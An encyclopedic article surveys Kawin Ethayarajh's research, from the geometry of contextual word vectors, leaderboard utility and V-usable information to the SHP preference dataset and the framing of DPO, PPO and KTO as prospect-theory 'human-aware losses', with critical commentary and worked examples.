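# Kawin Ethayarajh on KTO and human-aware preference alignment of language models

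## Ethayarajh's career, early work and the background to preference training

Kawin Ethayarajh is a computer scientist and an assistant professor of applied AI at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. He is best known for his work on alignment, here meaning the further training of an already fluent language model on people's judgements to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. Developers usually collect those judgements as comparisons between two answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and four co-authors published in 2024, instead learns from labels that mark a single answer as good or bad. Its mathematical form comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people perceive gains and losses. The same paper also makes a larger claim, harder to test than the method, that established training methods succeed partly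 because they already reflect human biases such as loss aversion.

Ethayarajh took a BSc in computer science at the University of Toronto and a PhD at Stanford, where the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky advised him. In 2022 he received an Outstanding Paper award from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) for work on measuring how difficult a dataset is. He was an intern at the company Contextual AI when he worked on *KTO* (2024) with Xu and colleagues. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton and joined the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business in July 2025. Booth's biography of him lists KTO and Stanford Human Preferences, a large dataset of human preferences over text, as his best-known work.

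He calls his field "behavioral machine learning". In Chicago Booth's *New Faculty Advance AI*, he says machine learning "is not a sterile industrial process", because the behaviour of consumers, firms and states constrains it, much as hardware does. He aims to borrow formal descriptions of that behaviour from economics and build algorithms around them.

A recent essay of his, *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, borrows in the other direction, bringing ideas from machine learning to economics. It responds to a 2026 post by Alex Imas and Arpit Gupta, who trained a transformer (the network design behind current language models) on data simulated from a standard macroeconomic model and found that it forecast far better than traditional statistical methods. Ethayarajh likes the result but doubts that it will carry over to real economies because of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976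 argument that historical correlations break when policy changes, since people change their behaviour in response. A network trained only on past inflation figures learns $p(y_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t})$ and can't detect a new regime until the figures have moved. Ethayarajh proposes that a model first infer the coming regime from news, speeches and policy statements, then predict the outcome given that regime. His example is February 2020, when a reader of reports from Wuhan could have reasoned from lockdowns to stimulus to inflation. The essay reports no experiment, and the example has the benefit of hindsight. The essay is also in slight tension with KTO, because it argues that models should learn structure from data, while KTO writes a theory of human choice into the training loss by hand.

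The publication list *Kawin Ethayarajh* includes only one title on AI risk or governance, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a broad report that he co-authored.

### Word vectors and the narrow cone

Language models represent words as vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. Older systems such as GloVe gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a river bank or a bank that lends money. Models from 2018 onwards compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) asked how much these vectors vary, and whether a model merely picks from a short list of senses for each word.

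He fed sentences from a set of public similarity tasks into three models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and kept words that appeared in at least five different contexts. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the vectors that layer $\ell$ of a model computes for word $w$ in $n$ contexts, the word's self-similarity is their average pairwise cosine:

$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k} \cos(v_j, v_k)$$

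A value of 1 means that context has no effect. A second measure, maximum explainable variance, is the share of the variation in a word's vectors explained by their first principal component, the single direction that captures the most variation. It is an upper limit on how well one static vector could replace the whole set.

Raw cosines can be misleading, though. A self-similarity of 0.95 means that context barely changes a word's representation if random words have an average cosine of 0, but if that average is 0.99, the word's occurrences are less similar to each other than random words are, and context matters a great deal. Ethayarajh therefore computed the same quantities for randomly sampled words in each layer and subtracted them from the raw values.

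The baseline became the most cited finding. In nearly every layer of all three models, random words had clearly positive cosine similarity, so the vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, the average cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

After the correction, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers of each model. Stopwords such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values. This is good evidence against the idea that a word's representations come from a short list of senses, because "the" has hardly any senses. On average, a static vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's representations in every layer of every model. This was true of ELMo and BERT even before the correction, but GPT-2's uncorrected share was around 30% in most layers.

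Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined how much of this comes from the cosine measure itself. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions supply about 97% of the average similarity between random words. In two layers of XLNet, a related model, one dimension supplies more than 99%. When they removed the five largest contributors, the average cosine stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model, and occurrences of the same word were again plainly more alike than random words, even in the top layer. Setting GPT-2's dominant dimensions to zero barely changed its predictions.

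The cone does appear in the measurements, but it lies along a few axes that the model hardly uses. The impression that GPT-2's upper layers retain almost no information about which word they represent therefore does not hold. Timkey and van Schijndel reran the similarity measures but not the explained-variance measure, so their paper does not affect the 5% figure.

Ethayarajh had also suggested that penalising anisotropy during training might improve models, but later work gives this idea less support. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with controlled variations and found that no geometric measure they tried, including average cosine, reliably predicted performance. The geometry mostly reflected training choices such as batch size. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*,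 Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review several results suggesting that anisotropy is not simply a defect and may even help a model generalise.

### Utility and leaderboards

The economic vocabulary starts with *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020), an opinion paper about leaderboards, the public rankings on which natural language processing (NLP) researchers compete. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to a given person. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat both the practitioner who needs a model and the leaderboard itself as consumers of models. They concede that treating a leaderboard this way is odd, but it lets them compare the two consumers' utility functions directly.

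A model's utility to a leaderboard depends only on its rank. A gain in accuracy therefore raises that utility only if it lifts the model past a competitor, which makes utility a step function of accuracy. Practitioners benefit from any gain in accuracy. They also benefit from low memory use, speed, energy efficiency, robustness to unusual inputs and equal treatment of demographic groups, none of which affects a ranking by accuracy.

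In their example, a large version of BERT reaches 95% accuracy on some task and a smaller version reaches 90%. The other figures here are invented. Suppose the large model takes 300 milliseconds per query, the small one takes 100, and a user gains 1 unit of utility from each accuracy point. If this user loses 4 units for every 100 milliseconds of delay, the large model is worth 95 − 12 = 83 and the small one 90 − 4 = 86. A more patient user, who loses only 1 unit per 100 milliseconds, gets 92 from the large model and 89 from the small one. The two users should choose different models, but the leaderboard shows them the same ranking.

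Since no single ranking can suit everyone, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked leaderboards to require disclosure of model size, training time, energy efficiency, latency and performance on the worst-served group. Users could then weight these figures and rank the models themselves.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give no data on what practitioners choose, and they acknowledge that researchers were building more efficient models anyway, which complicates their argument. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of its language understanding. They reply that leaderboards did nothing to encourage this work. That is true, but it doesn't establish how much harm the missing incentive does.

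Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, turned the proposal into a working platform. Developers upload the model itself, and the platform runs every model on the same virtual hardware and measures performance, throughput, memory, fairness and robustness. To add up such different quantities it needs exchange rates. The platform sorts models by performance, takes each neighbouring pair, and divides the difference in a metric $M$ by the difference in performance. The average of these ratios, $\text{AMRS}(M)$, is the amount of $M$ that trades for one point of performance. If it is 0.5 gigabytes of saved memory, then a saved gigabyte is worth two points. The total is

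$$\text{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_M w_M \cdot \frac{M(x)}{\text{AMRS}(M)}$$

By default, half the weight goes to performance, and the other metrics share the rest. Users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes. On sentiment analysis, the default weights ranked T5, a large transformer with a performance score of 73.2, third and FastText, a much older and lighter classifier with a score of 53.3, last. After a user shifted weight to throughput and memory, FastText moved up to third.

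The default ranking also put FastText just below a dummy program that gives the same answer to every input. The dummy program gets a perfect 100 on fairness and robustness because the platform scores both by altering inputs (swapping "he" for "they" or adding typing errors, for example) and checking whether predictions change. The exchange rates come from the trade-offs among submitted models, so they reflect what developers built and are weak evidence of what users want. Ma and colleagues present them as a starting point for users to adjust.

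### From next-word prediction to DPO

In the leaderboard papers, utility is a model's value to the person choosing it, while in the alignment work it is an answer's value to the person judging it. Alignment training has to turn that judgement into a change in the model's probabilities.

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Supervised finetuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers that it should imitate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate the limits of imitation with a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers.

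The next stage therefore uses preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, with a label saying that a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. To learn from pairs, developers need an assumption about where preferences come from, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r^*$ and that the gap in reward sets the odds:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

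Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two steps. First, developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that scores answers, so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible. Then they train the language model, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, to maximise

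$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual optimiser is PPO. The procedure is online, meaning the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score, which makes training slow and often unstable.

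Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

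Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between them. The term cancels. What remains is a loss that uses nothing except the probabilities from two language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

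The subscript $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$, and $\hat r_i$ is the implied reward of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss on a pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the other. The gap between the implied rewards becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.139$, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

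Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a stronger push for pairs that the implied reward currently ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. The KL penalty still acts through the reference model inside the loss, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO-based RLHF, and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups DPO and its descendants as "direct alignment algorithms", which take gradient steps on preference data without an intermediate reward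 model.

DPO still needs pairs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that preference data are scarce and expensive to collect. A user who clicks thumbs-down on one answer supplies a $y_l$ but no $y_w$, so the DPO loss cannot use that label.

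## Measuring datasets, collecting preferences and testing human ratings

Preference pairs are scarce and expensive, so it matters how much a model can learn from existing ones. Ethayarajh had already developed a way to measure this for any labelled dataset. His group later used it on preference data, including a large dataset of its own.

### Usable information

Researchers often judge a dataset's difficulty by the gap between the best model's score and a human's. This gap is a single figure for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which examples are hard or why. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, which won the ICML award, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) proposed a finer measure.

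They built on $\mathcal{V}$-usable information, a quantity from Xu, Zhao and colleagues' *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It counts only the information that a given family of models, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract. One such family is every model that a researcher could obtain by finetuning BERT. Suppose someone encrypts film reviews. By Claude Shannon's classical definition, the encrypted text holds as much information as before about whether each review is positive, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A language model can't, so classifying the reviews becomes far harder for it.

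The definition compares two uncertainties about the label $Y$, one without the input $X$ and one with it:

$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that model $f$ assigns to the correct label given the input, and $f[\varnothing](Y)$ is the probability it assigns given a blank. $\inf$ means the lowest value that any model in the family can reach. In practice, researchers finetune the same model twice, once on real inputs and once on blanks, and test both versions on held-out examples. V-usable information is the drop in uncertainty from $H_\mathcal{V}(Y)$ to $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$, in bits.

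Ethayarajh and his co-authors added a version for single examples, pointwise V-information (PVI). If $g'$ is the model finetuned with inputs and $g$ the one finetuned on blanks, then

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

In a task with three equally likely labels, the blank-input model gives each label a probability of 1/3, which leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits of uncertainty. If the model that sees the input gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, only 0.152 bits remain, and the PVI is about 1.43. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.05, the remaining uncertainty is 4.32 bits and the PVI is about −2.74, so the model would have done better without the input. The average PVI over the held-out set is the dataset's V-usable information.

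The main test case was SNLI, a benchmark in which a model must classify whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Across the three labels, BERT extracted an average of about 1.19 bits. When Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words, it still extracted about 1.11, so word order hardly mattered. When they removed the premise, it extracted 0.57 bits, nearly half the total. A model shouldn't be able to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, so the hypotheses must contain accidental clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts. These include words such as "nobody" and "not", which strongly signal a contradiction.

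A dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither had a similar weakness. BERT could extract 0.724 bits from the full text and 0.490 from just 50 potentially offensive words. A classifier could therefore do well by spotting slurs and still miss hateful posts that contain none.

Very low PVI can expose labelling errors. One of the ten hardest SNLI test examples pairs a premise about an Asian woman laughing with the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing", labelled "entailment". Its PVI of −7.90 means that BERT gave that label a probability of about 0.14%. But the same list includes a premise about women enjoying table tennis with the hypothesis "Women are playing ping pong", which is correctly labelled "entailment" and has an even lower PVI of −8.71. A low score is therefore a reason to check an example by hand, because deleting such examples automatically would also remove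 some that are correct but hard.

Difficulty in this sense is relative to a model family and to the data distribution. A dataset that is hard for BERT may be easy for a larger model, and a high score may only mean that the models have found a shortcut. The estimates are noisier when models can extract less information from the data. Correlations between PVI scores from different small models were above 0.8 on SNLI, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a benchmark of grammatical judgements.

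Researchers have since used the measure beyond benchmarks. *The Gray Area* (2026) uses PVI to estimate how hard Reddit moderators' decisions are to predict. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied it to over six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, select or pass over each listing, then measured how well a finetuned Llama model could predict the choice from the text. Listings from before ChatGPT's release contained 0.645 bits of usable information, out of a maximum of 1, and later ones contained 0.143 bits more. In a survey on the same listings, the information usable by people fell by a statistically insignificant 0.015 bits.

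Frey and Ethayarajh take this as a sign that listings are adapting to AI shoppers, either through deliberate design or because sellers copy successful rivals. The data are observational and can't establish the cause, but two checks narrow the alternative explanations. Having GPT-5-mini rephrase the old listings added only 0.018 bits, and drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no rise over the same period.

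### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

SHP takes its preferences from votes that Reddit users had already cast on millions of answers. According to Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* page, the dataset has 385,563 preferences in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Each example has a post with a question or instruction and two human-written replies.

Vote counts alone would be misleading because early comments get more exposure. Suppose one answer appears at 9:00 and another at noon, and by evening the morning answer has a score of 40 and the noon answer 15. The morning answer may lead only because it had three more hours to collect votes. If the scores are the other way round, the noon answer has overtaken a rival with a head start, which is much better evidence that readers preferred it. SHP keeps only pairs like this, where the comment with the higher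 score is not the older one. (The page's formal selection rule has the order backwards, but its explanation and its data fields both make the direction clear.)

SHP's creators chose well-known forums where users value helpful answers and where replies need some objective basis. They dropped comments by moderators and by the person who asked, and required the rest to have at least one net upvote. A successor, SHP-2, has 4.8 million preferences from 70 Reddit forums and 59 sites in the StackExchange question-and-answer network. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses four of SHP's forums as test domains.

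Ethayarajh says SHP was one of the few datasets used to align Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Touvron and colleagues (2023) confirm this in *Llama 2*, but SHP supplied only 74,882 of the 2,919,326 comparisons in their reward-model data, or about 2.6%. Meta's own annotators supplied almost half. The team used public datasets to train its first reward models while it gathered its own data, then kept the public datasets in the mixture because they did no visible harm.

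In the same paper, Meta tested SteamSHP-XL, a preference model that SHP's creators had trained on SHP and on helpfulness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. It picked the preferred answer 75.7% of the time on SHP but only 52.8% on Meta's helpfulness data, where guessing would give 50%. Meta's data were hard for every model (GPT-4 scored 58.6% and Meta's own helpfulness model 63.2%), but very little of what SteamSHP-XL had learned carried over to choices between a chatbot's answers.

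Votes may reward things other than helpfulness, such as jokes, popularity or length. Length is the easiest of these to test, and Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) did so in *Data Checklist* by measuring usable information. Their checklist covers five quantities: the information in the whole input, in one attribute alone, in everything except that attribute, and the information the whole input adds beyond each of those two parts. A researcher can require each quantity to be above or below a small threshold, usually 0.01 bits, which makes ten possible tests. For instance, a good hate-speech benchmark should contain information beyond its swear words.

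On SHP, the small model T5-base could extract 0.117 of a possible 1 bit of information about which comment readers preferred. The difference in length alone gave 0.066 bits, more than half as much. When Zhang and colleagues removed the length difference by repeating the shorter comment until it matched the longer one, 0.031 bits remained. This edit is crude because the repetition reveals which comment was shorter, but the figures together suggest that length matters a great deal.

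Comment length also affects the models that learn from these votes. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on the remaining pairs with DPO. Its answers averaged 57 words, compared with 109 after training on the unfiltered data, and its accuracy at predicting preferences on held-out pairs fell by only 0.11%.

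Filtering by PVI itself had mixed results. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, dropping the examples with negative PVI, about 18% of the data, raised preference accuracy from 60.4% to 64.6%. Dropping the same number at random gave 60.7%. On UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's scores, the filter removed almost half the data and accuracy barely changed. KTO handles noisy labels in its loss function instead of filtering them out.

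Zhang and colleagues left humour to future work because simple scripts can't detect it. The choice of forums should limit humour's influence, but nobody has shown by how much. The effect of popularity is better documented. Reddit displays scores publicly, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so a later comment that pulls ahead may keep rising partly because it is ahead. The posting-time rule corrects for a head start but not for this herding. SHP's creators warn that, because of this effect, the labels may differ from what independent voters would choose. They also note that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

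SHP is good evidence of which written answers Reddit's voters reward, but these biases make it much weaker evidence of what a particular user would find helpful.

### What average ratings assume

Researchers can avoid herding by paying people to judge texts independently. In the standard protocol, crowdworkers score each text from 1 to 5, and researchers rank the systems by average score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky examined the assumptions about raters behind this averaging in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022).

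They continue the economic approach of their leaderboard paper, treating a text generator as a lottery whose prizes are the texts it might produce. A rating estimates how much utility one text gives the rater, so an average rating estimates the lottery's expected utility. Ranking generators by average rating matches a person's preferences only if that person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, as in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Behavioural economists, including Kahneman and Tversky, have found many situations in which people don't choose this way.

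Averaging ratings on a 1-to-5 scale can also mislead, even when the rater is perfectly rational. The numbers give an order, but averaging them treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Rounding can also reverse a preference. Suppose a rater's true utilities run from 0 to 5 and are rounded up to give ratings. System X always produces texts worth 3.0, which get a 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. The true averages are 3.0 for X and 2.6 for Y, but the average ratings are 3.0 and 3.5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such reversals can happen only when the systems' true averages are less than one point apart. Gaps this small are common because most new systems are small improvements.

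Averaging ratings across people also assumes that everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives them the same scores. If one rater uses the whole of a 0-to-100 scale and another stays between 45 and 55, the first has about ten times as much influence on the ranking. In machine translation, researchers can approximate this agreement by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation. Good stories differ too much to provide such reference points.

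Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA), lets each rater decide how to weigh the outputs. Each person reads several outputs from two systems and estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that one system writes better than the other. Researchers average these estimates across people and test whether the result differs significantly from 50%. The method assumes that people can report such a probability without systematic error, but it doesn't require them to maximise expected utility or to share a scale.

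To compare the two protocols, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recruited 90 crowdworkers. Each saw five writing prompts with five stories per prompt, one by a human and one by each of four sizes of GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). The crowdworkers didn't know which writer was human. The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat ada, and the human and davinci to tie.

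| Comparison | Expected result | SPA: chance that the first is better | Average rating, first minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada and human | human better | 42.0% (significant at 10%) | −0.82 (significant at 1%) |
| babbage and ada | babbage better | 68.8% (significant at 1%) | +0.64 (significant at 1%) |
| curie and babbage | curie better | 63.0% (significant at 1%) | +0.32 (not significant) |
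| davinci and curie | davinci better | 57.5% (significant at 1%) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| human and davinci | tie | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 (significant at 10%) |

By their count, which uses a lenient 10% threshold, SPA recovered all five expected results and the ratings only two. At the usual 5%, SPA would miss the human's win over ada and the ratings would recover the tie between the human and davinci, leaving SPA with four results and the ratings with three. SPA would still do better at ordering the larger GPT-3 models, where the differences in ratings were in the expected direction but not significant.

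Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a lack of statistical power can't explain this, because at the observed effect sizes every test had almost full power even at the 0.1% level. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the table, since a test with nearly full power to detect a gap of the observed size would normally have found that gap significant.

The expected tie is also open to doubt. It is based on *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark and colleagues, 2021), in which evaluators choosing between human and GPT-3 text identified the author correctly only 49.9% of the time. But a reader who can't tell which story a machine wrote may still like one better. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), raters scored GPT-3's stories above human ones on the same collection of writing prompts. That study isn't conclusive, because it also relied on ratings and cut the human stories to ten sentences, but it makes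 it less certain that davinci's lead in the ratings was an error.

SPA estimates how likely people are to prefer a system but not how strongly they prefer it. The strength of that preference matters to a company deciding whether an upgrade is worth the money. SPA also needs many different raters, each of whom must read enough to judge. In a second experiment, which used images, people who had seen only one example from each system were surprisingly confident, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing at least four.

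SPA also cannot supply training data for a method such as DPO, because it gives one probability for two whole systems and DPO needs a label for every pair of answers. Alignment still depends on judgements of single answers and on the assumptions needed to combine them. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and even the annotator's psychology into one number.

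## Human-aware losses: prospect theory applied to model training

Ethayarajh used prospect theory, a formal account from behavioural economics of how people's judgements depart from the objective worth of an outcome, to rethink what alignment training optimises. Kahneman and Tversky set out the theory in 1979 and extended it in 1992. It holds that people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth. The second hundred dollars of a gain or loss matters less to them than the first (diminishing sensitivity), and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion).

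Tversky and Kahneman asked people what certain sum they would accept in place of various gambles, and described the answers with a value function:

$$v(d) = \begin{cases} d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a gain } (d \ge 0) \\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a loss } (d < 0) \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the outcome minus the reference point. The parameters differ from person to person, with medians of $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. For someone with the median curve and a reference point of zero, a gain of \$100 has a felt value of $100^{0.88} \approx 57.5$, and a loss of \$100 has a felt value of $-2.25 \times 57.5 \approx -129.5$. Doubling the gain to \$200 raises its felt value only to about 106. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing \$100 has an expected value of \$60, but its felt value is $0.8 \times 57.5 - 0.2 \times 129.5 \approx 20$, about the same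 as a guaranteed \$30. This person would therefore choose a guaranteed \$35 over the gamble.

### From dollars to probabilities

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the dollars with implied reward, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. They then defined a family of training losses, which they call human-aware losses or HALOs. (A training loss is the quantity that training reduces, and has nothing to do with losing money.)

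To compute a HALO, start with an answer's implied reward, $r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $l(y)$ is a positive scaling factor. Subtract the reference point, which is the average implied reward of answers drawn from some distribution $Q$. Pass the difference through a value function $v$ that never decreases, and multiply by a coefficient $a$. Because training lowers the loss, a negative $a$ favours the answer and a positive one counts against it. The HALO is the average over the feedback data, plus a constant:

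$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Only the implied reward and $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference model. A HALO therefore takes the same value whenever those two models are identical, since every implied reward is then zero.

DPO fits this form if $l = \beta$, $a = -1$, $v(z) = \log \sigma(z)$, and $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected answer. The reference point is then the rejected answer's implied reward, and the formula becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$, the DPO loss. In prospect-theory terms, the preferred answer is a gain if its implied reward is above the rejected answer's, and a loss if it is below.

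The resulting curve is only loosely like Tversky and Kahneman's. If the preferred answer is ahead by 1, $v$ rises by 0.38 from its value at the reference point, and if it is behind by 1, $v$ falls by 0.62, so the loss counts about 1.6 times as much as the gain. For a difference of 0.1 the ratio is only 1.05, whereas in the median human curve it is 2.25 at every size. DPO's curve bends downwards throughout, with no kink at the reference point. Any curve with this shape, including the utility curves of classical economics, gives losses more weight than equal gains. The shape of DPO's curve comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to preferences, without any assumption about loss aversion.

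PPO's clipped loss multiplies each token's advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected that token turned out to be, by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved more than a set margin, often 20%, in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the loss. To fit this into the definition, Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the old policy as the reference model and the advantage as the coefficient. Their value function is an exponential with a ceiling for good tokens and a floor for bad ones. The reference point has to be zero, so they choose for $Q$ a blend of the old and new policies under which the implied reward averages zero. The proof is valid, but they offer no evidence that readers compare text with such a blend. Below the ceiling the curve bends upwards, so for a good token a small gain counts slightly more than an equal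 loss, the reverse of loss aversion.

### Does the human-aware form improve training?

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and an offline version of PPO with two methods that are not human-aware losses. Conditional SFT marks each training answer with a "good" or "bad" token and later prompts the model with "good". Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) penalises the model unless the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin, and adds an imitation term. They used each method to train Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion on a mixture of SHP, Anthropic's comparisons and the OpenAssistant conversations. GPT-4 then judged each model's answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness against the answers that SFT would have used as targets.

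The HALOs did at least as well as the other two methods at every size. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above, a range that included just two models, both Llama. Those two were also the only models to reach a 50% win rate with a HALO. Up to 7 billion parameters, alignment added almost nothing to SFT, so a difference between losses would have been hard to detect in the smaller models.

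More surprisingly, an offline version of PPO matched DPO at every model size except 30 billion parameters, where it fell well behind. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave PPO stored answers instead of fresh ones, and replaced the learned reward model with a dummy reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. A learned reward model may therefore matter less than researchers had assumed. To get this result, the team kept the reference model fixed, let probability ratios range from 0.25 to 4 instead of the usual 0.8 to 1.2, and added a KL penalty. Even then, the method was sensitive to its settings.

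Contextual AI released the models and code from this line of work. Ethayarajh explains in *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO* that the Archangel suite has 56 models, covering seven sizes and eight alignment methods on the same three datasets. Other researchers can use it to study, for example, whether helpfulness and harmlessness improve at the same rate as models grow. Contextual AI also maintains HALOs, a code library that implements DPO, KTO, PPO and other losses. According to its documentation, *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the developers have revised it heavily since the KTO paper, adding support for LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights.

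The comparison gives little support to the idea that alignment losses succeed by reflecting human biases. The four methods differ in many ways, and Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a simplified SLiC to save time. More importantly, conditional SFT and SLiC fall outside the family because their losses vary even when the policy and reference model are identical, a property unrelated to loss aversion. SLiC's margin term has much the same shape as DPO's curve, since it penalizes falling short of the margin but does not reward exceeding it. The experiment may show only that measuring a model's progress against a reference model helps.

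The definition is also very permissive, because a value function only has to be non-decreasing. A straight line qualifies, even though it has neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend this by arguing that some people are risk-averse about losses as well as gains, and that implied reward is already a logarithm, which changes the curve's shape. Both points are fair, but the definition still contains very little that is specifically human.

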